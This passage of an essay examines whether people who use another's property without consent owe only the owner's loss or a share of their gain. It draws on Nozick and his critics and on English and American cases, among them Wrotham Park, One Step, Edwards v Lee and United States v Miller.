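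The proviso lets the herder who builds the fence keep the entire gain of $120, which seems as one-sided as paying only $40 for the field. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), objected that the proviso compares a person's position after someone else takes the land only with what it would have been if the land had stayed open to all. The other herder might instead have fenced the pasture himself and had the $160. Or the two might have owned it jointly, so that neither could fence it without the other's consent. They would then have bargained over the $120, and he would probably have received some of it.

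Rothbard objects from the opposite direction, arguing in his Mises Daily article that compensation can never make it permissible to cross a boundary and can only repair the wrong afterwards. On his view, nobody may break into a house and smash the furniture because he is willing to pay for it. He also accuses Nozick of setting a "just price" for blackmail, when he thinks the only just price is one that both parties agree to. The charge is awkward for Nozick, who knew of no acceptable theory of a just price. But Nozick had objected to setting *all* prices at the point one party likes best, so he can consistently give a reason for doing so in some cases.

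Rothbard himself rejects the proviso and says that people who arrive too late to acquire land must bear that risk. On his view, the herder who built the fence would owe the second herder nothing, not even the $40.

According to Warren, the philosopher Eric Mack argued in 1981 that Nozick's treatment of unproductive exchange makes rights depend partly on consequences, which would undermine Nozick's libertarian conclusions. Mack also thought that Nozick moves from treating rights as boundaries to treating them as liabilities, so that others may cross them if they pay. The two tower cases help show why someone might worry about this, since the man owns the same land and has the same right to build on it in both, yet what he may charge depends on his motives and on whether the woman would be better off without him.

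Warren argues that Nozick never held rights to be absolute, even within ordinary limits. Many libertarians allow exceptions when consent is impossible, when a catastrophe is imminent, or when a small crossing prevents a worse one. Nozick adds exceptions for risk and compensation. Warren sees no principled way to limit these exceptions, since small changes in how much risk is acceptable, or in what counts as just compensation, greatly change what people may do to one another. He also sees a tension in requiring compensation for an act that supposedly violates no one's rights.

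If Nozick allows the driver to be paid less than full compensation, a defender of restoration might ask why the farmer can't pay the neighbour merely $40. Nozick's exception is for risk, and the farmer does not take the field to protect himself from any danger. Warren is right that Nozick gives no precise rule for deciding how much risk is too much, but even a generous reading of the exception would not cover the farmer.

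The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that only the farmer took what another person already owned. The neighbour owned the field, so the farmer should pay what her consent would have cost him. The second herder never owned the pasture. He was free to use it, as everyone was, but he could not have kept anyone out. The first herder therefore didn't need his permission and doesn't owe him a price for it. The second herder did have grazing worth $40 to him, and the proviso protects that.

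The reply works less well for the driving ban. The man owns his car, and the ban limits what he can do with it. But Nozick found it hard to see how a theory of natural rights could determine which risks people may impose on others, so the man may never have had a right to impose this one. That could explain why he gets no share of the $7,000, but not why he should be left $1,000 worse off for other people's safety. Someone who accepts the reply could still think he should receive the full $3,000.

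Ownership does not explain the sham tower either, since the man owns his land and may build on it. The explanation is that there is no gain to divide. The woman had her view before he drew up his plan, and if she pays him she will have the same view and less money. By contrast, moving the field from a use worth $40 to one worth $100 creates $60 that nobody had before. There is also a gain when the author leaves out a fact worth $800 to him and $3,000 to someone else, which is another reason to think Nozick should have let him ask for part of it.

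The reply does not fully answer Cohen, because it assumes that the pasture was originally unowned rather than jointly owned by both herders. Nozick points out that believers in collective ownership must also explain how a group comes to own a territory and why outsiders have no say over it. This is a fair demand, but it does not show that land was originally unowned. If land was unowned, his position is consistent, though a great deal then depends on who arrives first. The first herder can fence the pasture and keep the whole $120, but anyone who later takes it from him without asking owes him a share of the gain.

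## Is the lost chance to bargain part of the loss?

There are two ways to argue that the farmer owes the neighbour more than $40 for taking her field. The first is that she lost more than $40, because she could have sold him her consent for, say, $70. The second is that she lost only $40, but he owes her part of his gain on some other ground. The first looks safer because most people already accept that someone who takes a thing without asking should make up the owner's loss. If the other $30 is also a loss, the neighbour doesn't need a theory about gains.

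Both arguments can lead to $70 for the field, so a crossing that does the owner almost no harm is a better test of them.

### A harmless crossing

Suppose the neighbour also owns a bare hillside that she never uses. While she is away, a film company shoots a scene there and leaves the place as it was. Her reservation price was $10, for the trouble of checking the gate afterwards. The next best location would have cost the company $10,000 more, so it would have paid her up to $10,000. Restoration therefore costs the company $10 and leaves it with a gain of $9,990.

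Suppose also that the neighbour and the company would have agreed on $4,010 if they had negotiated beforehand. She would then have been $4,000 better off than if the company had never come. Whether she lost that $4,000 depends on what the company would have done if it had not filmed without asking.

| What the company would otherwise have done | What the neighbour lost |
|---|---|
| Asked her and paid $4,010 | $4,010 |
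| Used the other location | $10 |
| Asked her with a probability of one in four, and otherwise used the other location | $1,010 on average |

Under the first argument, the company owes the amount in the right-hand column. Under the second, it could owe the same sum in every row, because it used the same hillside and made the same gain in each case.

### Would there have been a sale?

Nozick's definition of full compensation does not specify what the crosser would have done if he had not crossed. If the farmer would otherwise have asked for the field and paid $70, the neighbour is $70 worse off than she would have been, so full compensation, read literally, is $70. Full and market compensation would then be the same. Nozick thought they usually differ, so he presumably assumed that the crosser would otherwise have left the victim alone.

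If we go by what the company would have done, the payment depends on its habits. A company that always pays for its locations but forgot to ask this time owes $4,010, while one that never pays anyone owes $10, because it would have gone elsewhere rather than make an offer. It would be strange if a policy of never paying reduced what a company owes.

To avoid this, we could compare the neighbour's actual position in every case with the one she would be in if the company had asked and the two had agreed on a price. But if the company would never have asked, she did not lose $4,000 in the ordinary sense. We would be choosing that comparison because we think the company *should* have asked. The payment would then be based on her right to decide who uses the hillside, which is a version of the second argument.

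The first argument works best for people who regularly sell permission. Merges (2025) discusses patent owners, who have the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time. When an owner does not sell products that use the invention, Merges treats a "lost licensing opportunity" as a harm, and the usual remedy is the estimated fee for a licence. He thinks this works well for a specialised research company that often licenses its inventions. Likewise, if the neighbour hired out her hillside to film companies every month for $4,010, it would be natural to say that an unpaid shoot cost her that sum.

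Brean (2015), in *Ending Unreasonable Royalties*, takes the opposite view about patent assertion entities, companies that make money by demanding payment from people who use their patents. He argues that compensatory damages must make up for an actual harm, and that an owner who cannot prove one should get only a nominal sum. Brean and Merges both treat compensation as an answer to harm, but they disagree about when a missing fee is a harm. If there is good evidence that the user would have paid, it is hard to deny that the owner is worse off. But the neighbour has never thought of hiring out her hillside, and if the company would have gone elsewhere, under Brean's reasoning she would get next to nothing. Courts sometimes award a fee based on an imagined bargain, but we can't tell from this practice whether the fee compensates for a loss.

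### The chance to sell depends on the rule

Suppose the company would certainly have asked. The neighbour's lost sale still can't show that a society should forbid people to film without permission. Someone might argue for that rule as follows:

1. If the company may film and pay $10, the neighbour loses the $4,000 she would have made by selling her permission.
2. Takers should make up the losses they cause.
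3. So $10 is not enough.

The first step is true only if the company would have needed her permission. If anyone may film on the hillside and pay $10 afterwards, the company has no reason to offer more, so the neighbour never had a chance to earn $4,000. The argument therefore assumes the rule it is meant to support, that the company needs her permission.

Coleman and Kraus go further. On their account, an owner whose right consists only of a liability rule, which lets others take and pay, is not even free to seek a sale on her own terms. They suggest that a society might choose such a rule if it expected owners to underestimate their own losses badly. They also describe a rival account on which the owner may seek a sale but others may take without her consent and pay compensation, so the neighbour would still find no buyer at $4,010.

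The same difficulty affects the amount. If courts made companies pay $500 for filming without permission, and did nothing else to them, no company would offer the neighbour more than $500. If courts made them pay $6,000, she could hold out for more. The court's figure limits the price she can get, so we can't use that price to check whether the court chose the right figure.

Nozick relies on a similar point when he says that a banned epileptic driver's loss does not include the payment he could have bargained for. The man could charge other people for staying off the road only "were he allowed to perform the action", and the ban removes that permission. A defender of restoration could say the same about the hillside. What the neighbour could have charged for her consent depends on her power to refuse, and a rule that lets companies film for $10 removes that power.

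Nozick does not draw this conclusion about ordinary boundary crossings. His objection that restoration is unfair does not depend on the lost sale, because it can hold even if the victim has lost nothing more. The remark about the driver suggests that he would not have counted the neighbour's share as part of her loss.

The defender of restoration also argues in a circle if he says that $10 is enough because the neighbour lost only $10, since this assumes that she had no power to refuse. If the law already gives her that power and the company ignores it, she may well have lost a valuable chance, and she can claim that loss in court without circularity. But neither side can use the size of her loss to settle what the law should be, because the size of the loss depends on the answer.

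### The owner who would never sell

The owner who would have refused every offer for her field is a problem for the first argument too. Suppose the neighbour dislikes films so much that she would have refused any sum for the hillside, even though $10 leaves her no worse off. She lost no chance to sell, so under the argument she is owed only $10. But if the payment is supposed to respect her right to decide, it should not be smaller because she would have said no.

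Loren Lomasky discusses a similar refusal in *Compensation and the Bounds of Rights*, a chapter of *Compensatory Justice*, edited by John Chapman (1991). He starts from Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Lomasky adds a sign on the door forbidding anyone to enter, ever, even in a blizzard or a nuclear holocaust. He thinks the hiker may still go in, so the break-in cannot be justified by assuming that the owner would have agreed to it for a reasonable price.

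In an ordinary case, a safe prediction that someone would agree is not enough either. Suppose I know that you would let me paint a moustache on your portrait of Immanuel Kant for $10,000. As Lomasky points out, I am still not allowed to put the money in your bank account and start painting. He distinguishes compensation from a purchase price, since someone who buys furniture can burn it without infringing anyone's rights.

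Accepting money afterwards does not turn the crossing into a sale either. Coleman and Kraus argue that Richard Posner, an American judge and leading economic theorist of law, is committed to the view that victims consent to a taking when they accept full compensation for it. They reply that victims could then withhold consent only by refusing the compensation. But the neighbour can cash the company's cheque and still object to what the company did.

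If an owner would never sell, what market compensation could mean for her depends on why she would refuse. In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson compares two owners who refuse to give up property that someone needs to destroy to save a life. One won't let anybody snap a toothpick that means nothing to him, and the other won't give up the last photograph of his dead mother. Thomson thinks we may certainly snap the toothpick. She suggests that the strength of a right over a thing varies with how much the owner values it, and that some possessions matter so much to their owners that we may not take them even to save a life.

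The neighbour's refusal could be of either kind. If filming on the hillside would upset her as much as losing $1 million, full compensation is already $1 million, and the company should have stayed away. If she would have refused any price merely on principle, full compensation is $10. A court could still charge the company what an ordinary owner would have asked, perhaps $4,010. This may well be fair, but it would not compensate her for a lost sale, because she would never have sold.

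### A claim to the gain itself

The second argument needs a different reason for the payment. In *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice* (2000), the Canadian legal theorist Ernest Weinrib defends gain-based awards, which courts measure by what the wrongdoer gained. On his account, an owner has the exclusive right to deal with her property, including the right to profit from it. If someone uses the property without permission and profits, the gain belongs to the owner for the same reason that the property does. It doesn't matter whether she would have sold her permission or used the property herself. If strangers pick apples from my tree, the apples are mine even if I would have let them rot.

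This explains why the neighbour who hates films has as good a claim as the one who would have sold. But if the right to the hillside includes the gains from using it, the company should seemingly hand over all $10,000, and Nozick's objection to giving the whole surplus to one side would apply again. The apples also differ from the film company's gain, because the tree would have borne them without the strangers, whereas the $10,000 saving required both her land and the company's plan to film there. The company needed her agreement to have this gain, which is a reason to give her some of it but hardly a reason to give her all of it.

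The account also fits some rights better than others. Suppose a man wins a $10,000 bet by pinching a stranger. The stranger could have sold him permission, but it is odd to call the winnings a profit from the stranger's arm. Mysoor, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* about awards based on licence fees, notes that calling a right something its holder can license raises the question of whether anyone can "use" that right. Hillsides and inventions clearly have uses. The stranger's claim to a share of the winnings, however, probably has to rest on the need for consent rather than on the idea that the stranger's property produced the gain.

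Coleman and Kraus would object to deriving any of this from the idea of a right alone. For them, which claims come with a right depends on what a society wants its laws to achieve. They describe two ways of combining a right to negotiate with a right to compensation:

- On the first, either an agreement beforehand or full compensation afterwards makes the transfer legitimate. Once the taker has paid, the owner has no further claim.
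- On the second, only an agreement makes the transfer legitimate. Compensation makes up the loss, but the taker has still violated the owner's right, and she keeps a claim against him.

Coleman and Kraus think that existing law contains both kinds of right. When a ship damages a dock and the shipowner pays for the repairs, we can plausibly see the payment as making the use of the dock legitimate. Nobody would see a drunk driver's payment to his victim that way. If the neighbour's right is of the first kind, $10 is all the company owes. If it is of the second kind, the neighbour still has a claim after the company pays $10, but Coleman and Kraus do not discuss whether a share of the gain would satisfy it. They also note that a court's award need not match the price the owner would have accepted, so their basic measure is the value the owner lost, as the court sees it.

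### Is a share compensation or restitution?

Someone might object that Weinrib has moved from compensation to restitution. Compensation makes up for a loss, while restitution, in the sense relevant here, makes someone give up a gain. For the hillside, compensation would be $10 and restitution up to $10,000. United States patent law separates the two, at least in theory. Lemley's *Distinguishing Lost Profits from Reasonable Royalties* describes patent damages as designed to compensate owners for their losses, not to punish infringers or take away their profits.

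A payment of $4,010 is hard to classify as a loss or a gain, because we can describe it as a fee that the neighbour failed to receive or as a fee that the company saved. Mysoor reports that much of the debate about licence-fee awards has been over whether they are compensatory or restitutionary. The amount can't settle this, since it is the same on both descriptions. The case of the hillside owner gives us a better reason to choose, because the company saved a fee but she didn't lose one, as she would never have sold.

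Even if a share is not compensation, the company may still owe it. But the objection shows that the usual reason for making up losses does not extend to the rest of the $4,010. The principle that wrongdoers should not profit is not enough to justify paying the neighbour either. Lomasky quotes an essay in which Coleman holds that justice requires cancelling wrongful gains as well as wrongful losses, but that this principle does not settle how. As with the farmer's $60, a fine paid to the state would cancel the film company's gain without giving the neighbour anything.

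Lomasky replies that this leaves out what the wrongdoer owes to the particular person he wronged. Suppose the owner of a doughnut shop tries to ruin a rival by pouring oat bran into her batter, and health-conscious customers then flock to her shop. She has gained from the sabotage, but Lomasky thinks she still has a complaint against him, and that it would not be improper to make him pay punitive damages. So a victim who lost nothing can have a claim to money. But the example does not support a *share* of the gains, because the saboteur gained nothing. The size of a payment for disrespect need not depend on what the wrongdoer gained, since a film company that sneaked onto the hillside would have been just as disrespectful if it had gained nothing.

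To show that a wrong entitles the person wronged to a share of the gain, we need either Weinrib's claim about ownership or Nozick's claim that it is unfair for one side to keep all the benefits. I think Nozick's claim is more persuasive in the hillside case, since the gain depended on both sides.

### What the taker owes when he had good reason to take

Thomson and Lomasky both discuss people who take things to save a life, and neither gives the owner a share of the benefit. In Thomson's main example, a child will die without a drug that its owner keeps in a locked box on her porch, and nobody can reach her to ask. Thomson thinks we may break the box and take the drug, but must then offer the owner "some, if not all" of what it cost her. In Thomson's view, everyone involved should share the burden of meeting the child's need fairly, so the owner should bear the same share of the cost as each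 of the others. If the box and the drug cost $100 and four people took part in the rescue, they and the owner should each bear $20, so the owner should receive $80. This is less than full compensation, and Thomson prefers not to call it compensation.

Lomasky thinks that the hiker owes the cabin's owner the whole cost of the damage. Neither did anything wrong, but the hiker caused the damage to save his own life and has reason to regard paying for it as "a splendid bargain". The owner has no such reason to bear the cost. This explains why the hiker should pay for the furniture, but it does not entitle the owner to any of his benefit. Lomasky also bases compensation for wrongful crossings on the victim's loss. He requires the wrongdoer to make the victim at least as well off as before, though he also allows punishment.

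Others doubt that the hiker owes even that much. Philip Montague, to whom Lomasky is replying, held that someone who acts permissibly owes no compensation. Spafford rejects the general principle that anyone who infringes a right must compensate for the costs. He argues that this principle causes problems when the infringer is blameless, and that it conflicts with a plausible form of luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck.

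These views count against a share in rescues, but the film company was not rescuing anyone. Thomson would have the drug's owner paid less than her full loss because the others took on a burden for someone else's sake, and the company took on no such burden. Another of Lomasky's examples is closer to the film company's case. A business called Rachel's Rescue Service runs a shelter next to the cabin and charges about ten times what the damage to the cabin would cost, say $1,000 rather than $100. The hiker can afford the shelter but breaks into the cabin to save money. Lomasky thinks he acts wrongly, because he could have saved himself without infringing anyone's rights.

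If the hiker pays the cabin's owner $100, he has saved $900 by using her cabin. The owner did not lose a sale, since he would otherwise have gone to Rachel. Rachel did lose a sale, but she had no right to the hiker's business, as Lomasky notes of a later version of the story. So losing a bargain does not by itself give someone a claim. If the cabin's owner should receive part of the $900, it must be because the hiker used her cabin without her consent.

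## What have courts awarded when someone took first and paid later?

Courts have often had to put a figure on claims like the neighbour's, and they have three ways of doing it. They can award her loss, which is restoration. They can estimate the price that reasonable people would have agreed on for her consent, which is close to Nozick's market compensation. Or they can make the taker hand over his gain. If a court somehow knew the two reservation prices for the field, $40 and $100, the measures would give these results:

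| Measure | The farmer pays | Her part of the $60 surplus | His part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her loss | $40 | nothing | $60 |
| A price that gives her 5% of the surplus | $43 | $3 | $57 |
| A price that gives her a third | $60 | $20 | $40 |
| A price that gives her half | $70 | $30 | $30 |
| His whole gain | $100 | $60 | nothing |

The fractions in the middle rows come from an English case about houses. The judge chose 5%, despite evidence that landowners in that position commonly ask for a third or a half.

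When someone plants another person's field without permission, a court usually awards the owner a reasonable rent, so it rarely needs to know either side's reservation price. If similar fields rent for $45, the owner gets $45, and her share of the surplus depends on that local rent. Cases are harder when the thing used has no market rent or the owner has lost nothing.

### A price for consent that nobody gave

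In 1914 Lord Shaw, a judge in Britain's highest court, imagined a man who takes a horse from a livery stable without permission, returns it unharmed and refuses to pay, saying, "The horse is none the worse; it is the better for the exercise." Lord Shaw thought the man still owed the price of hiring it. He distinguished "restoration", which makes up a loss, from "price or hire", a separate principle for people who use another's property without lawful authority. In the case before him, a company that had sold machines infringing a patent had to pay even for those it sold in a territory where the patent's owner could not have traded.

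In *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018), the UK Supreme Court kept this rule for property but explained it as compensation. It reasoned that someone who uses land without permission prevents the owner from charging for the use, and takes "something for nothing, for which the owner was entitled to require payment". The court therefore treated the lost chance to bargain as part of the owner's loss.

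That explanation does not fit easily with the best-known English award of this kind, *Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes* (1974). The owners of an estate had sold some land under a covenant that allowed building only to plans they had approved. The covenant also bound later owners of the land. Developers bought an area that the approved plans had left open and built 14 houses on it without asking. The estate did not lose any value. Mr Justice Brightman refused to order the demolition of the houses, which people had already moved into, but he thought it unjust to let the developers keep their profits and pay nothing. He awarded what the estate might reasonably have asked for relaxing the covenant, and set it at 5% of the developers' expected profit. He chose such a low figure partly because the estate's owners had known that the land was for sale as building land and had not objected.

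The owners would never have relaxed the covenant, because they felt an obligation to the existing residents, but Brightman assumed they could have been persuaded. Courts that use this measure imagine a bargain between a reasonable, willing buyer and seller, even though one of the real parties would have refused. This gives a figure even for an owner who would never have sold, which Nozick's market compensation does not. But the estate would never have agreed to a fee, so it did not lose one, and the payment is hard to describe as compensation.

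Lord Nicholls made this objection in *Attorney General v Blake* (2001), saying that such awards compensate for a loss only if "loss" is given "a strained and artificial meaning". The UK Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that control over land is a valuable asset and the wrongdoer deprives the owner of its value. This is a good reason to make the developers pay something. But Brightman based the sum on the developers' profit because the estate had no financial loss he could measure.

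Owners with similar covenants have also received almost nothing. In *Surrey County Council v Bredero Homes* (1993), two councils asked for the sum they could have charged a developer for permission to vary its housing scheme. They had suffered no other loss, and the Estates Gazette reports that the court awarded them only nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a breach. The councils had not asked for an injunction, an order to stop or undo the building. Brightman's award was a substitute for an injunction, and the court in *Bredero* had no power to award a substitute. So the councils received no share of the gain, for a reason that had little to do with its size or whether the developer deserved to keep it.

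### A promise not to compete

The Supreme Court case concerned One Step, a company that provided housing and support for young people leaving care. Its founder sold her half of the company for £3.15 million and promised not to compete with it for three years. She had already set up a rival firm, which began trading in the same areas within a year. She and a former colleague later sold that firm for £12.8 million.

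One Step's experts put its loss at £3.4 million to £4.6 million. They estimated it could have charged £5.6 million to £6.3 million for releasing the two women from their promises. The lower courts let One Step choose the higher measure. The UK Supreme Court held that One Step could claim only its actual loss, and sent the case back for a judge to assess that loss.

Lord Reed, who wrote for the majority, said that a price for consent is the proper measure of damages only when the right that was violated is itself a valuable asset, such as the right to control land, intellectual property or confidential information. A promise not to compete protects a company's profits and goodwill. He found it difficult to see what else the company could have lost if those had not suffered.

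This distinction is hard to defend as fair. One Step could have charged for its consent just as a landowner could, and the founder also took something without paying. Lord Reed accepted that any contractual right can be described as an asset, but he said that only for some rights does a breach cause a loss equal to the right's value even when the owner is no worse off financially. A defender of restoration denies that this is true of any right, including a right to land. Lord Sumption, who agreed with the result for different reasons, suggested that One Step's right was quite like property, because the founder had taken back part of the goodwill she had sold.

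Lord Sumption also had an unusual view of what reasonable people would agree on. He argued that a seller whose interest is purely financial has no reason to demand more than she expects to lose, and that a reasonable buyer has no reason to share profits that come from his own skill or effort. If we applied this to the field, the price would be $40, and the neighbour would get no more from a negotiated price than from restoration. Lord Sumption did not apply it this strictly, since he accepted that someone who uses another person's land owes rent even when the owner has lost nothing.

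Reasonable sellers routinely ask for more than the lowest price they would accept, so Lord Sumption's argument does not describe how reasonable people bargain. His seller always agrees to the price the buyer likes best, which is the result Nozick objected to.

### Making the taker hand over his gain

Around 1916 L. P. Edwards discovered a cave under his land in Kentucky. He named it the Great Onyx Cave, advertised it, built a hotel near the entrance and charged tourists to go in. His neighbour, F. P. Lee, sued him in 1928 because part of the cave ran under Lee's land. Edwards argued that he had done Lee no harm. Lee's part was a hole about 360 feet below the surface, the only way into it was through Edwards's entrance, and the tourists had not damaged it.

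In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), the Kentucky Court of Appeals nevertheless made Edwards pay a third of his net profits from the tours. Lee's land lay above 2,049 of the 6,450 feet of cave that Edwards showed to the public, and above 12 of the 31 sights he advertised. A third of the profits from 1925 to mid-1930 came to about $23,600, and the court added 6% interest. The judges had no market rent to go by, and they relied on the principle that a wrongdoer should not profit from his wrong.

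This award is usually treated as an example of the third measure, since the court gave Lee's side all the profit it attributed to his property. Edwards kept his hotel profits and could deduct the costs of running the tours, but he got nothing extra from Lee's section for finding the cave and making it famous. A third of the profits also looks like a rough division of a gain that neither man could have made alone, because Edwards needed Lee's section for the full tour and Lee needed Edwards's entrance.

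The length of the passages is a poor measure of how much Edwards gained by crossing the boundary. Several witnesses said that one of the best attractions was an underground river, which was almost entirely on Lee's side. Without the river, Edwards might have lost well over a third of his profits if most tourists came to see it, or very little if they would have come anyway.

Judge Thomas agreed with the award but not with the reasoning. He said that a trespassing farmer would owe only rent, and that he had never met a case in which one had to hand over all his profits from a crop. He also worried that if Lee owned a separate section of the cave, he could wall it off and ruin the rest as an attraction. He proposed that the landowners should own the whole cave jointly, in proportion to the length under each one's land. Lee would then receive his third as a co-owner but could not close any of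 the cave, so he would have a claim to part of the gain without the power to prevent it.

A decade later, the Washington Supreme Court decided *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen Co* (1946). E. L. Olwell had sold his half of an egg-packing business to Nye & Nissen but kept an egg-washing machine, which he stored nearby. The company took the machine out of storage without telling him and used it about one day a week for three years, saving about $10 in wages each day it was used.

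The court held that Olwell could choose between damages and the company's savings. The savings came to $1,560 over 156 weeks, but the judges reduced the award to $900, or 58% of the company's gain, only because he had asked for $25 a month. Before suing, he had offered to sell the company the machine for $600, so the company paid $300 more for using it than it would have paid to buy it.

English courts seldom make someone who breaks a contract hand over the profits. The main exception is *Blake*. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union and fled to Moscow, wrote an autobiography in breach of a promise not to reveal official information. The government had lost no money, because the information was no longer secret, but the court held that it was entitled to whatever his publisher still owed him. The judges stressed that such an order was only for exceptional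 cases in which other remedies were inadequate.

### Why a jury may not start from half

In American patent law, a patent owner is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty when someone infringes the patent. Courts usually work this out by asking what fee the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated just before the infringement began. The sums can be very large. *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014) concerned a $368 million jury award against Apple for infringing VirnetX's patents on secure internet communication, partly through the FaceTime video-calling feature.

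In one of several estimates, VirnetX's expert calculated the extra profit FaceTime had brought Apple and divided it using the Nash bargaining solution, a theorem that, under certain assumptions, gives two bargainers equal gains. He started at 50% each, lowered VirnetX's share to 45% because Apple had more bargaining power, and arrived at $588 million.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, overturned the award. It held that anyone who relies on the theorem must show that its assumptions fit the two parties. The expert had not done this, nor had he explained why Apple's greater power justified a split of 45 to 55 instead of some other figure. The judges feared that once jurors had heard "half", they would hesitate to move far from it even if the evidence supported a different share. Three years earlier, the court had rejected a similar rule of thumb that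 started patent owners at 25%.

The court also objected to the amount to which the expert applied a royalty in another estimate. He took 1% of the price of each device, from $199 for an iPod Touch to $649 for an iPhone. Those prices also paid for the screens, cameras and processors, which VirnetX had not invented. The Kentucky judges had similarly left out Edwards's hotel. If the farmer grows wheat on ten fields and only one belongs to the neighbour, his profit from the other nine doesn't affect what he owes her.

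The judges were deciding what evidence a jury may hear, not whether half is a fair share. They accepted that the expert was right to focus on the extra profit from the patented feature, and they would presumably have let him argue for an even split if he had shown that these particular companies would have agreed to one. In the field example, $70 would likewise need support from facts about the farmer and the neighbour, such as what else each could have done.

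### What decides between the measures?

The taker's state of mind matters a great deal in the American cases. The Washington Supreme Court quoted a rule from the *Restatement of Restitution*, an influential summary of American law, under which someone who knowingly takes a benefit wrongfully must also give up the profit he makes from it. Someone who was no more at fault than the owner may keep such gains. A farmer who knew the field was not his might therefore owe $100, while one who had honestly misread a map might owe only a fair rent. In English contract law, by contrast, whether a breach was deliberate does not affect damages. The lower courts in One Step's case had treated the founder's deliberate breach as a reason for a higher award, and the UK Supreme Court said this was a mistake.

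A recent case suggests that the owner's power to refuse can matter most. English law gives some property owners a right of light, which stops neighbours from building in a way that leaves the owners' rooms too dark. In the High Court's *Cooper v Ludgate House Ltd* (2025), the owners of two London flats complained that a new 19-storey office tower, Arbor, took some of their light. The judge agreed but refused to order part of the tower demolished. Instead, he awarded them a price for their consent, based on an imagined negotiation in August 2019, just before the tower rose above ground.

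The law firm Kennedys, in *Rights of light*, sets these awards beside the fall in the value of the flats:

| Owner | Loss in the flat's value | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Cooper | £20,000 | £350,000 |
| Mr and Mrs Powell | £60,000 | £500,000 |

The owners had claimed much more, a third of the increase in the site's development value, according to *Bankside Yards and beyond*, by the law firm Forsters. The judge thought this excessive, in part because the developer would also have had to pay other people with similar rights. He also declined to follow the sums other residents had accepted, because the developer had calculated them with a formula and had not really negotiated. The decision settled a doubt about the Supreme Court's ruling by confirming that courts can still award a negotiated price for the loss of rights like these, as Wilberforce Chambers' *Interference with rights to light*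 (2025) notes.

Arbor is one of eight towers planned for the site, and the others could take more light from the same flats. For those towers, the local council has used a statutory power that stops the flats' owners from blocking construction. The owners will be able to claim only the fall in the value of their flats. Because they could once have refused to allow Arbor, they can get a share of the developer's gain from it, but not from the tower beside it, even though both take light to which they have a right.

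The Wrotham Park estate itself was later in a similar position. A public authority used its statutory powers to build on other land subject to the estate's covenants, and the Court of Appeal ruled in 1993 that the owners were not entitled to a price for their consent.

### Do the awards show that a share is fair?

Judges in England, Kentucky and Washington have all rejected the argument that a borrower owes nothing if he does no harm. This counts against restoration to some extent, since the judges were deciding real disputes and could easily have awarded a token sum. But they had aims besides dividing gains fairly. The Washington Supreme Court warned that excusing the egg company would be "subversive of all property rights". If companies could use other people's stored machines for nothing, owners would have to guard them. Making the company hand over its savings discourages such use, whether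 or not Olwell, the machine's owner, deserved the money.

The awards are even less help in deciding how large a share should be. A few months after Brightman chose 5%, a tribunal allowed a developer to build six flats despite a covenant in favour of a local council. It valued the right to develop the land at £19,000 and gave the council half, £9,500. The Court of Appeal upheld the award, but treated it as payment for things like loss of view, which the tribunal had not tried to value. Later courts have favoured much smaller shares in cases of this type. Lord Carnwath, one of the judges in One Step's case, reviewed these decisions and found it hard to see a principled basis for choosing a figure between 5% and 50%.

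Future settlements may not provide better evidence, because people bargain with the courts' awards in mind. Kennedys expects that after the London case more neighbours will ask for a share of a developer's projected profit, and that settlements will become more expensive. If they do, they will partly reflect the £350,000 and £500,000 awards, so we could not use them to confirm that those awards were fair.

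The London flats also show why we can't infer what is just from what the law awards. If the owners deserved a share of the gain from Arbor because the developer needed their consent, it is odd that a council could remove their claim to a share of the gain from the next tower by making their consent unnecessary. The council's action won't make their rooms any lighter, and the developer will still profit. Either the owners will receive too little for the later towers, or something about a public decision to build justifies leaving them without a share.

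## What are people owed when land is taken for a public project?

A government that takes land for a road or a dam usually owes the owner the land's market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Nozick's market compensation can be higher, because it also includes whatever the owner would have gained by bargaining. If an authority can build a bridge only on the neighbour's land, for example, she could have bargained for a high price. Market value leaves out the authority's special need for her land, along with any rise in land prices that the bridge itself causes.

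### Leaving out what the project adds

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the American rule in *United States v. Miller* (1943). The federal government planned to dam the Sacramento River in California, which would flood part of a railway. By March 1936 surveyors had staked out possible routes for a new line, one of them across land then mostly covered in uncleared brush. Developers bought plots in the area, and a settlement called Boomtown grew up there. Congress gave the project final authorisation in August 1937, and in December 1938 the government went to court to take a strip of land through Boomtown.

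The owners asked for what their land was worth on the day the government took it. The trial judge told the jury to leave out any increase after August 1937 that came from the project, and the Supreme Court agreed. Three of the owners had already received advances of $850 each. The jury awarded them less, so they had to repay the difference with interest.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". The Court understood this as a duty to leave the owner as well off financially as if he had kept his property. He is owed only for his loss, so he can't claim any of the taker's gain. The Court also objected to speculation. Once people knew that the railway would probably cross Boomtown, a buyer might pay more for a plot there because he expected the government to pay more still. If the government then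 had to pay that price, it would be paying extra because of its own plans.

That is a good reason to ignore bets on the size of the award, but the rule also excludes real increases in value. Suppose two plots are each worth $1,000, and a new station will make land nearby worth $1,500. The government's plan has always included the first plot, so its owner gets $1,000. The second plot is just outside the plan, so its owner can sell for $1,500. Under *Miller*, she would get $1,500 even if the government later extended the project and took her plot too.

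British courts have a similar rule. In 1941 the British government agreed to lease land in Trinidad to the United States for a naval base, and took a limestone quarry to supply the builders. The owner's compensation initially included an extra £15,000 because the base had made the limestone more valuable. In *Pointe Gourde Quarrying and Transport Co Ltd v Sub-Intendant of Crown Lands* (1947), the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, disallowed the £15,000. Lord MacDermott said that compensation cannot include an increase "entirely due to the scheme underlying the acquisition".

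The Pointe Gourde rule can also help owners. Under the UK Supreme Court's later restatement, courts must disregard decreases as well as increases in value that come solely from the project. If plans for a motorway reduce the price of a house from £200,000 to £150,000 before the authority takes it, the owner should get £200,000. A legal survey published by the National Academies Press reports that American courts have generally refused to compensate owners when the government's planning lowers the value of their land, although some have moved the valuation date back to avoid this result.

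### Does the power to take remove the claim to a share?

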